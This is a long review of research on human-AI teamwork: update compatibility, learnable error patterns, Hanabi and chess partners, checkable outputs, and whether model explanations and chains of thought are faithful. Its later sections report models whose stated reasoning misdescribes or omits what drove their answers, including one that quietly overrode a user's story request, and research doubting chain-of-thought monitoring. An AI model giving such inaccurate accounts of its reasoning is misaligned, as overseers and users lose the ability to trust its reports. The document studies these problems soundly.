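What users know about a system's weak spots can stop being true when developers replace the system, unlike a good chess idea learned from AlphaZero. Chandrasekaran and colleagues asked in 2017 whether a person's theory of AI mind would become outdated as systems improved. In studies they describe as informal, people who had learned to predict one program that answered questions about pictures could also predict another. This is plausible, because some of Vicki's habits came from its training data, and programs with similar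 training would share them. The researchers still suggested that users get to know a system again after every major update. The coding agents' uneven results in unfamiliar languages suggest that less carries over between systems with different training.

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, studied what happens when an update makes a system more accurate but moves its mistakes. They found that such an update can make the person and the system worse at their joint task, because the person goes on trusting the system where it used to be right. They proposed measuring an update's compatibility with its users' experience as

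compatibility = number of cases both versions get right / number of cases the old version got right

An update is fully compatible, with a score of 1, if it makes no new mistakes. Accuracy alone is a poor guide to compatibility. Suppose an update raises a system's accuracy from 80 to 85 cases in 100, leaving 15 mistakes. The compatibility score is 80/80, or 1, if the old version also got all 15 of those cases wrong, but 65/80, or about 0.81, if it got them all right.

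In an invented example, an office assistant processes 50 invoices and 50 contracts with the help of an AI system. She has learned that it never makes mistakes with invoices but often does with contracts, so she accepts its work on invoices and does the contracts herself, getting 45 right. The developer is considering two updates.

| | Old system | Update A | Update B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoices the system gets right | 50 | 40 | 50 |
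| Contracts the system gets right | 30 | 45 | 35 |
| System's accuracy | 80% | 85% | 85% |
| Compatibility with the old system | – | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Joint accuracy if she keeps her old habits | 95% | 85% | 95% |

Update A corrects 15 of the old system's mistakes on contracts and adds none there, but it makes 10 new mistakes on invoices. If she doesn't notice, their joint accuracy falls by ten points, although the system's own accuracy rises by five. She can recover half of the loss by learning the new pattern and doing the invoices herself, if she is as good at them as at contracts. Update B also corrects 15 old mistakes on contracts, but its 10 new mistakes are on contracts too. None of this affects her, because she does the contracts herself.

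Both updates have the same accuracy and the same compatibility, so the developer could not use either number to decide which one to release. The developer would also need to know which answers users accept without checking, because new mistakes do the most damage there. Users who have learned a system's strengths well will check fewer of its answers.

Bansal and colleagues examined three kinds of high-stakes prediction and found that standard training methods did not produce compatible updates. They proposed adding a penalty for new mistakes:

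training loss = ordinary loss + λ × loss on cases the old version got right

When λ is 0, the developer trains only for accuracy. A higher λ puts more weight on keeping the old version's correct answers, which usually lowers overall accuracy. Developers can set λ to choose how much accuracy to give up for users who know the old system.

The method is easiest to apply to a system that sorts cases into a few categories, when each case has a known right answer. Developers of a chatbot would first have to decide which requests to count and what makes a response right. They could still run a fixed set of common requests on the old and new versions and tell users where the new one is worse. Users also adapt to behavior that is neither right nor wrong, such as how long replies are or whether an agent asks before sending an email, so a new version could keep every correct answer and still surprise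 them.

### A study that continues through an update

To find out whether learning lasts, researchers would have to follow users for longer than one session. They could take people who already use an assistant at work and randomly assign some to a short course with feedback on the assistant's real successes and failures, while the others spend the same time using it as usual. Both groups would then predict how the assistant would handle new tasks, including kinds the course did not cover, and decide which tasks to give it. The researchers should repeat the test some weeks later, before any update to the assistant, to separate forgetting from changes in the system.

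After the developer replaced the model, some users would get no notice, some a list of what had changed, and some would repeat a shorter version of the course. If trained users did worse than untrained ones on tasks where the model had changed, their old lessons would be harming their performance. If a list of changes was enough to correct this, developers could solve much of the problem with little effort. The course should also teach some people specific weaknesses and others general principles, as Dasey recommends, to see which lessons still help after the update.

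The study would also have to count the time spent learning. If a two-hour course saves a user ten minutes a week, the user needs 12 weeks to recover the time. If the developer changes the model every two months and the lessons do not carry over, the user would have been better off skipping the course, unless it also prevented a mistake serious enough to justify the time.

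## Whether comprehensible behaviour improves joint work, and what it costs

Users would need less training if developers built systems whose mistakes were easier to learn, and this could be worth some loss of accuracy. Suppose one system gets 90 of 100 cases right, and nobody can foresee which ten it will get wrong. Another gets only 80 right, but all its mistakes fall in one recognisable kind of case, which a person handles correctly 95% of the time. Someone who accepts everything from the first system gets 90 correct answers. Someone who takes over the 20 difficult cases from the second gets

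80 + 20 × 0.95 = 99

This comparison is a little unfair to the first system, because its user does no work. If she also took over 20 cases, she would have to pick them at random, and the total would be 80 × 0.90 + 20 × 0.95 = 91. The second pair still does much better for the same effort. Its total stays above 90 as long as its user recognises more than about 53% of the difficult cases and takes over only those.

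These numbers are invented, and few real systems fail in such a simple pattern. Researchers have tested parts of the idea with simulated factories, card games, chess and a virtual kitchen.

### Mistakes that people can foresee

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, studied which error boundaries people can learn. Online workers watched objects of different shapes, colours and sizes pass along a simulated assembly line, and an AI called Marvin recommended whether to label each one defective. The worker could accept the recommendation or press a button that computed the right answer. Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one lost 16, and pressing the button earned nothing, so it paid to accept only when Marvin was more than 80% likely to be right. Because the rule for what counted as defective was random, workers could not learn to judge the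 objects themselves and could earn money only by learning when Marvin failed.

For one worker, Marvin failed on every small circle. She lost money on a small red circle and began to override Marvin on those, but kept accepting its advice about small blue ones. After several losses she learned to override it on those too, then made another mistake on a red one. After that she realised that colour didn't matter, and she made no more mistakes.

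Workers earned more when all of Marvin's mistakes were on objects with a single combination of features, such as red and square, than when the mistakes involved two combinations. They earned less when the objects had more visible features, which gave workers more possible patterns to consider. When Marvin failed on 70% or 85% of the objects that fitted the pattern and never on others, the share of workers who chose correctly rose over time. When it also failed on 15% of the objects outside the pattern, that share stayed close to half.

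Those stray mistakes did more than hide the pattern. Even a worker who knew it perfectly would have earned little by accepting Marvin's advice outside it, since

0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent

per object on average, compared with 4 cents when Marvin made no stray mistakes. Bansal and colleagues therefore advise developers who have two equally accurate models to choose the one with less random errors, and to consider giving up a little accuracy for a simpler error boundary.

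The experiment probably makes such boundaries look easier to learn than they are. Each condition had 25 workers, and the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring quarter to exclude people who were not trying, which may also have excluded some who tried and failed to learn. Outside the game, the person who takes over from the AI can make mistakes, which the button never did. Requests to a chatbot also vary in far more ways than Marvin's objects did, and a chatbot's mistakes are seldom confined to one kind of request.

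Developers can help by telling users which cases to take over. *Interaction of Thoughts* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) describes experiments in which 40 students and an AI system labelled pictures that the researchers had blurred, rotated, reduced to outlines or otherwise altered. The researchers set the AI's accuracy for each kind of picture. In one experiment, the students listed the kinds they thought they should label themselves, and a warning sign then marked those pictures. In the next, the system combined each student's list with the AI's record of where it failed.

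Teams were most accurate with the combined list, less accurate with the student's list alone, and least accurate when students saw only the AI's answers. With the combined list, students spent over 30% less time on each picture than when they worked without AI. The AI was very inaccurate on one kind of picture, and seeing its answers there without any warning made students less accurate than they were alone, though the warnings recovered much of that loss.

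The last part of the study closely resembled the opening calculation. Students labelled only the marked pictures, and the AI labelled the rest without anyone checking. With the combined list, these teams were still more accurate than students who saw all the AI's answers and had no list. Every student used the combined list last, so practice may explain some of the improvement, although the researchers judged from a pilot study that they could ignore its effect. The pictures also had visible signs of difficulty, such as blur, whereas a legal question that a chatbot will get wrong may look like any other.

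### A good partner that people dislike

Some joint work cannot be divided into separate cases because each partner has to respond to what the other does. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game, players try to build five piles of cards in the right order, for a maximum of 25 points. Each player can see her partner's cards but not her own. They can communicate only through a limited number of hints about colour or number, so each has to work out why the other gave each hint.

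A program can become very good at Hanabi by playing with copies of itself, but in doing so it may develop conventions that no person would guess. One program averaged 24.0 points with a copy of itself and 9.2 with people, according to results collected in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021). Researchers had not standardised the conditions of such tests, so the two averages are only roughly comparable.

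Siu and colleagues then compared two partners in an experiment. SmartBot followed rules that its programmer had written. Other-Play had learned the game through reinforcement learning, which rewards a program for successful play. Its developers had designed the training to discourage private conventions. Twenty-nine people played three games with each partner, without knowing which was which.

The scores did not differ significantly, but people clearly preferred SmartBot. They trusted it more, felt they understood it better and it understood them better, and thought it was the better player. Three people scored 24 in a game with Other-Play, yet all three gave SmartBot the strongest possible preference. One of them scored 70 points over three games with Other-Play and only 35 with SmartBot.

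Experienced players disliked Other-Play most. They rely on recognising familiar situations, and a partner that breaks the usual conventions makes much of what they know useless. Some versions of Other-Play, for example, used a colour hint to tell the partner to discard her fifth card. People found working with it no more demanding than working with SmartBot, but their comments suggest this was often because they had given up trying to coordinate.

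With 29 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference in scores, so it does not show that the two partners were equally good. It also measured whether people felt they understood a partner, not whether they could predict its next move. Their dislike still matters in practice, because people who can choose their own tools may abandon one that would have helped them do better.

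This experiment left it unclear whether people dislike learned partners in general or only those that play like Other-Play. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025), a larger study by the same group, suggests they dislike only some learned partners. 241 people each played with two of eight programs, and some of the highest ratings went to programs trained by "off-belief learning", which starts from play based only on what the game itself reveals, without conventions. The strongest of these programs also averaged 24.2 points with a copy of itself, the highest of the eight. People can therefore like a learned partner at least as much as a rule-based one, and its developers don't necessarily have to make it a weaker player.

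The team's score was a poor guide to how people rated their partner. Excluding a program that moved at random, the correlation was 0.20, so scores accounted for only about 4% of the variation in ratings. The rate of obvious blunders, such as discarding a card after being told enough to play it, predicted ratings about as well as the score did. The researchers calculate that a rise of one percentage point in such discards would lower a partner's rating by about a quarter of the scale. But apart from the random program, none made this blunder in more than about 0.5% of its moves, so the calculation goes well beyond their data.

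Players could also press a button whenever a partner's move seemed questionable. Of the complaints about cards the AI had played, 43% were about cards it should have known were unplayable. The other complaints may include both real mistakes and good moves that people didn't understand. Siu and colleagues suggest either training AIs to avoid moves that look irrational or explaining such moves in advance. But avoiding them could rule out good moves like AlphaGo's move 37, which looked like a mistake until its purpose became clear.

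### Chess engines with a weaker partner

A strong chess engine can leave a weaker player in a winning position that she doesn't know how to play. Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* by pairing powerful engines with a weak partner, a version of Maia, the program that predicts people's moves. Maia's developers train each version on games by players of a particular standard, so it learns to make their mistakes as well as their good moves. Hamade and colleagues mostly used the weakest version, which imitates players at about the 20th percentile of an online chess site.

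In Hamade and colleagues' "tag team" game, each side had one strong engine and one Maia. Before every move, a coin flip decided which of the two teammates would play, and they could not consult each other. The strong engine therefore had to find moves that would still work if Maia took over. Hamade's group built three "skill-compatible" engines to do this and tested them against teams whose strong engine was Leela, an open-source version of AlphaZero.

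One of the three engines considered the four possible results of the next two coin flips and chose the move with the best average chance of winning. With Maia as its partner, it scored 66.5% against Leela's team, counting a draw as half a point. But in ordinary one-on-one chess against Leela, it scored only 14%.

Hamade and colleagues measured the drawbacks and benefits of this engine by calculating how much each move reduced a team's chance of winning compared with the best move available.

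| Average loss per move, in percentage points | Leela's team | Skill-compatible team |
|---|---|---|
| Strong engine | 1.16 | 1.37 |
| Maia | 4.21 | 3.37 |

The skill-compatible engine's own moves were 0.21 points worse than Leela's, but its partner's moves were 0.84 points better than those of Leela's partner, a gain four times as large as the loss.

In a second game, "hand and brain", the strong engine named a type of piece, such as a knight, and Maia chose a move with it. The best engine in this role used Maia's judgement to search through future positions. Its team won 60% of the points against Leela's team, although the engine won only 0.5% against Leela in ordinary chess. Being weaker does not by itself make an engine a better partner, though. Hamade and colleagues also tested a second Maia in the strong engine's place, and the results ruled out Leela's excess strength relative to its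 partner as the sole reason its team lost.

These results do not show that people would understand the skill-compatible engines better. The engines succeeded partly by setting traps for the other team's Maia, which is separate from helping a partner. The engine that looked ahead also had an exact model of its partner, which no engine could have of a person. Hamade and colleagues count a move as interpretable if a weaker player can follow it up well, whether or not she knows its purpose, so by their standard an AI system can be a good partner to someone who could not predict its moves at all.

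### Feeling understood in a shared kitchen

An AI partner could also adapt during the work by forming a picture of the person and revising it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration*, the experiment that Yin and colleagues cite against the idea that AI needs a theory of mind. In the final sample, 68 people worked with an AI agent to make burgers under time pressure in a simulated kitchen. The person and the agent had to avoid blocking each other in the narrow aisles and making the same burger twice.

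The agent ran on GPT-4o mini, a small language model from OpenAI. In some games it also had a "theory of mind" module. At regular intervals, this module had the language model summarise the player's habits, such as which orders she completed first, and suggest how the agent should adapt. Each person played three games with the module and three without it, and knew only that the two agents had different colours. The researchers also varied who could send messages. They used each person's best score with each agent, which gave these averages:

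| Who could send messages | Without the module | With the module |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 177.2 | 180.8 |
| Only the person | 175.6 | 168.5 |
| Only the agent | 168.5 | 169.7 |
| Both | 163.8 | 165.0 |

The module did not significantly change the score, but people felt that the agent understood them better when it had the module. This effect was fairly small, about a third of a standard deviation, and their sense of understanding the agent rose only about half as much. In their comments, people said they judged the agent mainly by its actions and felt understood when it complemented their work instead of repeating it.

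The score may have stayed the same partly because the module was not very good. When the researchers first tried the agent with a rule-based partner, it averaged 136 points with the module and 115.5 without it. They call this a significant improvement, but they ran only ten games of each kind, and the scores varied so much that the difference could be due to chance. Language models have improved a great deal since, and a better one might adapt well enough to raise the score.

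The groups in which both sides could send messages scored lowest. Most people who could send messages averaged fewer than one a game, because clicking a button took time away from cooking. Those who received messages struggled to pay attention to them, although some said that knowing the agent's plans had saved them unnecessary work. When time is short, a system may have to make its intentions clear through its actions, whereas someone reviewing a draft contract has more time to read an explanation.

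### The price of answers that people can check

Users who cannot foresee a system's mistakes may still catch them if they can check its output. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues trained a language model to write solutions to school mathematics problems that a much weaker model could check. People with limited time also became better at checking the solutions. But the model solved fewer problems than one trained only to get the right answer.

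Whether such a trade is worthwhile depends on how many mistakes get past the person checking:

undetected mistakes = wrong answers × share of them that the checker misses

Suppose a model trained only for accuracy gets 10 of 100 answers wrong, and its solutions are so hard to follow that the checker misses half of the mistakes. Five wrong answers get through. Another model gets 15 wrong but sets out its work clearly, and the checker misses only a tenth of the mistakes, so 1.5 get through on average. The second model is safer as long as the checker misses fewer than a third of its mistakes. If nobody checks, all the mistakes get through, so the first model is better because it makes fewer.

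The person also has to replace the wrong answers she catches, which would average 13.5 with the second model, compared with five with the first. She might also reject some correct answers, especially if the solutions are hard to follow. Checkable output therefore makes most sense where an undetected mistake does much more harm than a delay. As Bansal and colleagues point out, inspecting an explanation can also take as long as doing the task from scratch, and then the user would do better to work without the system.

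The loss of accuracy may be smaller with newer models on school mathematics, since the problems are much easier for them. It could be larger on difficult problems, if the most reliable methods are also hard for people to follow. A developer could try to avoid the loss by letting a model solve the problem however it can and then write a separate solution for readers. This would work for a mathematical proof, which readers can check without knowing how the model found it, but it would be riskier for a medical recommendation, because an explanation written afterwards could leave out what determined the answer.

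### When imitating people limits ability

Training a system to behave like people can make it comprehensible, but it can also limit what the system achieves. The weakest Maia took no points from Leela at ordinary chess. A version trained on better players would be stronger, but imitation alone would be unlikely to teach it ideas missing from human games, such as those the grandmasters learned from AlphaZero.

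The limit is less strict if developers use imitation to predict the partner and let the system choose its own moves. One of Hamade and colleagues' three engines started as Leela and then practised in teams with Maia, so it learned what a weak player was likely to do without having to play like one. The version trained for tag-team games still took 12.5% of the points from Leela in ordinary chess, and it beat Leela's team when each side had a Maia.

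The same approach has been useful in Hanabi. According to *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021), pairs of people on one website averaged 17 points, while the best rule-based programs averaged 15 with human partners. The paper's author trained a program to copy his or her own recorded decisions. A second program, which began by playing in a similar way, practised with this copy and kept the variations that raised the team's score. Its final style complemented the author's instead of duplicating it. But the higher scores came from games with the copy, and a program trained to suit one person may not suit others.

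An AI system loses little by imitating people when the best action depends mainly on what others expect. For example, a robot can keep to the usual side of a corridor, and a Hanabi player can give hints their usual meaning as long as that meaning conveys enough. Imitation loses more when a task has a right answer that people seldom find, such as the best move in a complicated chess position or an unfamiliar proof. Many jobs involve both kinds of decision. An AI system helping a scientist could report its results in a standard format and still propose an experiment that no scientist would have thought of.

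### Measuring the exchange rate

None of these experiments establishes how much accuracy a developer should give up to make a current AI assistant easier to work with. The abstract of *Navigating AI Errors* (July 2026) says that little earlier research had compared different patterns of AI errors. Researchers could do so with three versions of an assistant. The first would make its mistakes in a few recognisable kinds of task. The second would make just as many mistakes, but unpredictably. The third would also make unpredictable mistakes, but fewer of them.

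The researchers would randomly assign a version to each participant and let her decide which tasks to hand over. Comparing the two equally accurate versions would show whether a recognisable pattern improves joint work. The researchers could also vary the accuracy of the third version to find the level at which its users did as well as users of the version with the recognisable pattern. The difference in accuracy between those two versions would then be the most accuracy a developer should give up for the pattern. It would probably be smaller for tasks that people do badly themselves, because recognising a mistake does not help much if they cannot correct it.

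They should measure the quality of the finished work, the time it took and how well people predicted the assistant's mistakes, and report these separately from how much people liked the assistant. Questionnaires about people's experience of working with an assistant are improving. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) developed two, using data from 409 people, including 94 who played Hanabi with another person and with two programs. But the Hanabi and kitchen experiments show that a partner can change how people feel without changing the result, so a high rating does not show that the work improved.

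Hamade and colleagues' experiment also needs a version with human players. If people who play at Maia's level took over from the skill-compatible engines at random moments and won more often than those paired with Leela, that would suggest the engines' advantage does not depend on a partner whose habits they can calculate exactly. The researchers could also pause the game occasionally and ask the players what their partner was trying to do. If people won more often but could not answer, the engines would have made their partners' next moves easier without making their own behaviour more comprehensible.

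## Whether explanations and visible reasoning give real understanding

People can try to learn how a chatbot works by asking why it gave an answer or, with many current models, by reading the chain of thought it writes before answering. But an explanation can be persuasive without helping anyone predict what the system will do. Researchers test whether it helps by showing someone a question, the system's answer and its explanation, then changing the question and asking the person to predict the new answer.

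*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) calls this counterfactual simulation. In forward simulation, people predict the answer to the same question that the explanation is about. That is a weaker test for a chatbot, because its explanation often reveals the answer. For example, anyone who reads the explanation "all birds can fly" can tell that the model said yes when asked whether eagles can fly.

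### Predicting the next answer

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, applied the test to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can, a reader should expect it to say that penguins can fly too. That answer would be false, but it would fit the explanation. Chen and colleagues measured

precision = follow-up questions where the model answers as the reader expects / follow-up questions where the explanation implies an answer

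In one case, GPT-4 said a BLT, which contains bacon, was hard to get in Casablanca because people in Muslim-majority countries don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect it to say the same about pork belly, but it said pork belly was not hard to find.

On yes-or-no questions of general knowledge, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and between 81% and 84% for GPT-4. Explanations the models wrote before answering were no more precise overall than those they wrote afterwards. Precision was almost uncorrelated with how plausible people found an explanation (about 0.02). Training models on people's approval may therefore produce explanations that people like more but learn no more from.

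A precision of 80% does not show that the explanations helped, because readers might have predicted just as well from the model's first answer alone. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore compared predictions made with and without the explanation:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 86%, the gain is 0.06 / 0.20, or 30% of the possible improvement.

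They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The models made decisions such as whether a patient had heart disease or an employee was likely to leave, based on a short list of details. Most of the changed questions came from real records that differed in one or two details, such as the patient's age. Five language models, some of them among the 18, made the predictions. Every model's explanations helped, with gains of 11% to 37%, or 4 to 11 percentage points of accuracy. The average gain was 43% on questions about diabetes but only 6% on moral dilemmas.

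Depending on the model, about 5% to 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five predictors gave the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between doing nothing, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to do nothing and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

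Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer.

| Model family | Gain from its own explanations | Gain from another model's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

A model's own explanations helped more than outsiders' explanations in every model family, which the researchers take as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. But outsiders' explanations helped roughly nine-tenths as much, so most of the gain probably came from a sensible account of how any good model would decide the case, and such an account will help least when a model behaves unreasonably.

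### Explaining strange behaviour

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied cases of that kind. They had an AI agent search models' replies to real users' prompts for unexpected behaviour, then edit the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 attempts to explain code that produced random numbers from 2 to 11. The code named its two inputs "max" and "min", although "max" did not set the highest number the code could produce. When the agent renamed them "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake only once in 30 attempts.

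The researchers then asked other language models to predict whether a particular edit would change a model's behaviour. The predictors were no more accurate with explanations from two Qwen models than with the conversation alone. After the researchers trained the Qwen models to explain themselves, the explanations helped weaker predictors but misled stronger ones, because they contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. Tools that read a model's internal activity didn't improve predictions either. Displays of Vicki's workings had similarly failed to improve predictions in 2017.

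Karvonen and colleagues also found no sign of special self-knowledge. They successfully trained models to predict their own behaviour, but a different model trained on the same examples predicted it just as well.

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that their results differ from those of Mayne and colleagues because the tasks differ. A model that assesses a patient from a dozen details can name the ones that usually matter, but a model that misreads code because of a variable's name may not know that the name affected it. Karvonen and colleagues deliberately looked for odd behaviour, so their results do not describe explanations in general, though odd behaviour is what users find hardest to predict without help.

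### When people make the predictions

The predictors in both of these studies were language models. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, also tested 28 people, who predicted GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. The explanations raised their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%, but their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

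On the same kind of test, strong language models improved by about 15 percentage points and weaker ones by about 30. On the questions that people had also answered, a language model's prediction matched the person's only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Researchers therefore can't assume that an explanation that helps a language model predict will also help a person. The human sample was small and GPT-4 is old, so explanations from newer models may do better, but tests on models alone can't establish that.

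The participants' comments suggest that explanations help when they contain a rule that also applies to the changed question. For example, one participant read that American schools provide free or cheap lunches to eligible students, and used that condition to predict what GPT-4 would say about how many students are guaranteed lunch. Other participants inferred too much from a persuasive detail. After reading an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, one participant wrongly predicted that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. Users can guard against this by looking for a rule in the explanation and testing it on another question before relying on it.

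### Adding one way and describing another

A model can give an explanation that sounds right but describes the wrong process. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the sum, and another used the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that it ended in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

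The model could produce this account without lying, because nothing required its explanation of addition to match the method it used. It had learned to add during training by whatever method made its predictions more accurate, and it had learned to explain addition from people who use the schoolbook method.

For most users this does little harm, because both methods give 95. It matters when the model makes a mistake, because someone who believed the explanation would look for a forgotten carry when the estimate might have been too rough. She would not discover her misunderstanding from more sums of the same kind as long as the model got them right. A prediction test can therefore miss an unfaithful explanation unless it includes cases where the stated method and the real one give different answers.

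### Whether a chain of thought is thinking

Haiku gave its explanation after it had answered, whereas a chain of thought comes before the answer, and models are usually more accurate when they write one. In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues argue that users still should not read it as a record of how the model reached its answer. They prefer to call the text "intermediate tokens", after the small pieces of text that models process.

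Kambhampati and colleagues argue that developers typically reward a model for a correct final answer and ignore the steps before it, so nothing ensures that those steps are valid or lead logically to the answer. The text sounds human because models learned from human writing. When the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced its R1 model, it drew attention to an "aha moment" in one of the model's chains of thought. A person who writes "aha" has usually just realised something, but Kambhampati and colleagues see no reason to think that anything similar happened inside the model.

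They support this with experiments on mazes. Researchers trained models on mazes together with the steps that a standard search program took to solve them, so they could check whether the models' own steps were valid. They trained other models on steps that belonged to different mazes. These models solved new mazes about as well as the first ones, and sometimes better, although their steps made no sense for the maze they were solving. Length was also misleading, since a model trained on complex mazes often wrote extremely long chains of steps to cross an open space with no walls.

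The experiments show that a chain of thought can improve answers without being meaningful, but researchers had deliberately taught these models to write nonsense. A model that learned from sensible human reasoning may well use the meaning of what it writes. Kambhampati and colleagues accept that some passages may make sense as reasoning, but think users cannot count on it. They also cite experiments on Llama and Qwen models, which had already learned from human writing. Extra training on correct answers improved those models more when the steps were incorrect than when they were correct.

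In *Beyond Semantics*, Stechly, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) conclude that relying on visible reasoning to monitor AI is unwise where safety is critical, until there is better evidence that the reasoning matches what happens inside the model. Kambhampati and colleagues would have users check the answer itself, or rely on someone else having checked it.

Visible reasoning can also make users too trusting. Kambhampati and colleagues report a 2026 experiment in which people who could not check the answers themselves were more likely to accept an answer, right or wrong, when they were shown the chain of thought or a summary of it. Users of the best-known products often see only a summary, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not show the original text. A summary may be easier to read, but it can leave out a mistake that users could have seen in the original.

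### Which steps readers think matter

Even if a model uses what it writes, readers may misunderstand how. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, had DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3 solve school mathematics problems. They deleted one sentence at a time from each chain of thought and had the model regenerate a later sentence. If the later sentence's meaning changed, the deleted sentence had influenced it.

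Then 80 people with university degrees answered 50 questions about these texts. For each question, they saw one marked sentence and had to choose which of four earlier sentences had influenced it. They also saw how the marked sentence would begin without the influential one, and the best performers earned a bonus. They chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody scored above 48%. Experience with AI made no difference. On the 25 questions where at least half of the participants agreed, the popular choice was right only about 40% of the time. Participants scored 38% with DeepSeek-R1 and 21%, slightly worse than guessing, with Qwen 3.

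In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The marked sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct choice of earlier sentence was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without it, the model started to discuss what to work out first. A reader would naturally choose the sentence that gave the length of the sprints instead.

This example also shows a weakness of the test. The problem itself gave the length of the sprints, so the model could still read it there after the researchers deleted one mention. The sentence about breaking the problem down affected what the model wrote next, but it supplied no fact needed for the answer. A reader who chose the sentence with the length in it may have understood the mathematics. The experiment is good evidence that people cannot tell how a chain of thought will continue if one sentence is missing, but weaker evidence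 that they misunderstand why the model reached its answer. It also included no human-written reasoning for comparison.

Karvonen and colleagues found cases that affect what the user receives. They gave a small Qwen model a list of 14 television shows and asked it to choose two for a story. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 attempts and wrote in its chain of thought that the show had been a big hit. When the researchers moved the show from the top of the list to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 attempts. A reader who believed the stated reason would have expected the model to choose the show wherever it appeared in the list.

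Sometimes the visible reasoning leaves out the reason for the model's answer. Another user wanted an alternate history in which President Woodrow Wilson was "the world's first fascist dictator". The model wrote about a peace-seeking Wilson in 29 of 30 attempts, and 27 of its 30 chains of thought did not discuss how to portray him. When the researchers gave the dictator a fictional name, the peace-seeking version appeared only 3 times. The model's knowledge of the real Wilson had apparently overridden the request, but a reader could not have learned this from its reasoning.

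In both cases, the researchers found the cause by changing the prompt. Users can do the same, for example by shuffling a list and asking again before they trust the model's choice.

Users of AI agents can also look at what the system does. Kambhampati and colleagues treat an agent's commands to other software differently from its chain of thought, because the commands must be valid input for that software and may have irreversible effects. Someone watching an email agent should therefore pay more attention to a command to delete a message than to a sentence in its chain of thought about being careful.

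### What a model knows and what users think it knows

A user who cannot tell how a model reached its answer may still want to know how likely that answer is to be right. Researchers can estimate a model's confidence from the probability it gives its answer compared with the alternatives, but users normally see only the text. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared models' confidence with people's judgments of their answers. They showed people answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. The main experiments had 301 participants.

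People overestimated how often the models were right. The models' own confidence was also a better guide to which answers were right than people's judgments were, so the explanations did not convey all the useful information the models had. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

Steyvers and colleagues then had the models write explanations of three lengths, each with wording that expressed low, medium or high confidence. When the wording matched the model's actual confidence, people's estimates became more accurate and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This is one of the more practical findings about explanations, because a developer could apply it without knowing how the model reasons.

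The researchers had chosen questions that covered a wide range of confidence, and the models answered only 50% to 63% of them correctly. People used to better results might have overestimated the models for that reason alone, but this would not explain why they found longer explanations more convincing. The models are also old, but people may well still be tempted to judge an answer by the length of its explanation.

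Wording that matches a model's confidence can only be as informative as that confidence. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) distinguishes calibration, which is knowing how often one is wrong, from discrimination, which is knowing which answers are wrong. Suppose a model gets 75% of questions right and reports 75% confidence in every answer. It is perfectly calibrated, but its reported confidence gives a user no way to tell which answers to check.

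A common measure of discrimination is the chance that a model is more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Studies of realistic factual questions mostly report scores between 0.70 and 0.85. In an example from the same paper, reducing a model's errors from 25% to 5% by withholding low-confidence answers would mean withholding more than half of its correct ones. Users who check every low-confidence answer will therefore check many that are right and still miss some confident mistakes.

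### The value of a partly faithful account

Defenders of explanations can reply that an account can be informative without being complete. Mayne and colleagues argue that people should not discard self-explanations just because some are unfaithful, and they also got positive results when they used models' chains of thought instead. Karvonen and colleagues' predictors did better on a model that showed its reasoning than on models that did not. The reasoning may have helped, but the behaviours being predicted also differed.

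This is a good reply to the claim that explanations are worthless. It is less help to someone deciding whether to trust a particular answer, because she can't tell whether its explanation is one of the misleading ones. If she finds a false assumption about her request in the chain of thought, she has a good reason to check the answer, even though models sometimes reach correct answers through incorrect steps. She learns much less from finding nothing wrong, because the text may omit what mattered, as it did with Wilson.

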